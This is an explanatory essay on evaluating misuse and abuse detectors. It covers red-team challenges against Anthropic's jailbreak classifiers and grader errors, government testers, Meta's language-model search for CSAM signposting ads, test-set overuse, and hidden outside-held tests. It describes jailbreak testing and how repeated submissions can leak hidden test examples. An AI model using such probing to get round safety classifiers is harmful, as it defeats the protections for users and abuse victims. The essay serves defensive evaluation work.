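The grader made mistakes too. It refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculated that correcting the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. When so few people succeed, even a small grading error can determine whether a system appears to have withstood the attacks.

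### Later rounds and government testers

After the challenge, Anthropic said it would apply what it had learned to later versions. In the later tests with human attackers, described earlier, the final system with a probe had a lower measured rate of serious weaknesses than the chain of two classifiers. But the final system faced fewer attempts, so its 95% upper limit, by the usual formula for rare events, is about 24 weaknesses per million attempts, compared with about 18 for the chain. Even these limits are probably too low, because one person's thousands of attempts are far from independent.

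Outside organisations have also tested these safeguards. Anthropic credits the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, with attacking prototypes of the first system. For the newer designs, Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI. These acknowledgements show that outsiders tried to break the systems. To judge how well the systems held, a reader would also need to know how many hours the testers spent, what access they had and how often they succeeded.

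### Meta's search for harmless-looking advertisements

On 7 October 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that predators were increasingly using harmless-looking advertisements to lead people to child sexual abuse material on other websites. According to The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026), Meta now uses a large language model to look for such "signposting". In March, Meta (2026) had described experiments with more advanced AI for enforcing its content rules.

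As with a false job offer, the words in these advertisements may all be innocent, so Meta also examines where an advertisement leads. According to a company statement quoted in Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online*, once Meta has blocked a link, it deletes other advertisements, posts and comments that contain the link and rejects new advertisements with it at upload. This works only for destinations that Meta has already found, so a fair test of the language model would use advertisements for destinations that Meta has not yet blocked.

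Meta also uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its safety systems, and runs AI searches for material that older systems missed. An agent can test far more disguises than a human team, and can repeat the tests after every update. But if the agent and the detector use similar language models, the agent may fail to generate the disguises that the detector can't recognise.

The company reports totals but no success rate for the new language model or the agent. Between January and June 2026, it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content on Facebook and Instagram, and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them. In India, it acted on 5.3 million pieces and found over 98% before any report.

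These percentages are shares of the content that Meta acted on, so they leave out everything that it missed and nobody reported. They therefore don't measure recall. If there were another 30 million such missed items, Meta's systems would have found only about half of the total, but the published figure would still be 97%.

Outsiders have found some advertisements that Meta missed. *Broken Promises*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found paid advertisements on Meta's platforms that contained child sexual abuse material. Most promoted apps that generate images or videos with AI. Many came from accounts for apparently fake people or businesses, and these accounts often had no content and shared a profile picture. The group also cites a July 2026 BBC investigation that found advertisements for abuse material on Instagram in India. Some used explicit terms that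 a simple keyword list might have caught.

Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* reports that Meta told *Wired* that most advertisements of this kind had reached few people and that many predated its new AI checks at upload. If so, Meta could run the new checks on those older advertisements and publish how many would have been blocked. This would be a useful test, provided that Meta had not used the advertisements to build or adjust the checks.

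### How a test wears out

A test set gradually stops measuring how well a detector handles new disguises if developers keep using it to make decisions. The most obvious example is when they study each disguise the detector missed and add it to the training data. The next version may catch all of them, but that doesn't show whether it can catch disguises it hasn't seen.

Using the same test repeatedly to choose between detectors can also inflate the reported score, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 80%, and measures them all on the same 100 disguised advertisements. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will typically score about 87%. The team may choose that version and report a recall of 87%, although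 it would catch only about 80% of new disguised advertisements.

A larger test set can be reused more times before its scores become misleading. With 10,000 advertisements, the standard deviation of a score is only 0.4 points, and the best of the 20 versions would score just under 81%. But if all the disguises in the set are old, making it larger doesn't help measure how well the detector handles new ones.

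A test loses its value faster once it is published, because adversaries can read it to learn which disguises developers already know, and a language model may train on a copy from the web. Researchers have reused Trafficking-10k since 2017, so a new model's score on it may partly reflect years of choosing methods that did well on the same advertisements.

Developers can still use a worn-out test to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness, but they shouldn't present the result as performance on unseen attacks.

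### Who should hold the test

It is better for an outside organisation to hold the test, because a developer who holds it will be tempted to look at the failures and fix them. The developer could submit a detector and get back its recall and false positive rate, without seeing the examples it got wrong. The organisation would also have to limit submissions, because someone who submits hundreds of versions can learn about the hidden examples from the scores alone, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer learned about a filter by sending test messages.

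Developers need to see some failures to fix them, so the organisation could release part of the test after each round and replace it with new disguises, including some from people who have never seen the detector.

A trafficking test would contain advertisements that could identify victims and independent escorts, so publishing it could harm them. A university or public research agency with access to case files could instead run commercial tools such as Spotlight and Traffic Jam on the advertisements, and police forces could ask for the results before buying a tool. Police alone would be a less suitable source of examples, because they find many cases by the same signs that the software uses. Sex workers' groups could help collect the innocent advertisements, as Lugo-Graulich suggested for a larger study.

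Government institutes are better placed than most to hold tests of AI misuse classifiers. They don't sell the models, and they can employ people who are allowed to work with dangerous information. Because the UK institute continues to work with OpenAI, it can also try new attacks as the safeguards change, instead of relying on a fixed set of prompts. However, the institutes depend on companies for access, and a collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous if it leaked.

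Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Lee and colleagues found the conflicting labels on duplicate advertisements in Trafficking-10k because they had the data. If an outside organisation keeps its examples private, it should at least let independent reviewers check the labels before anyone relies on the scores.
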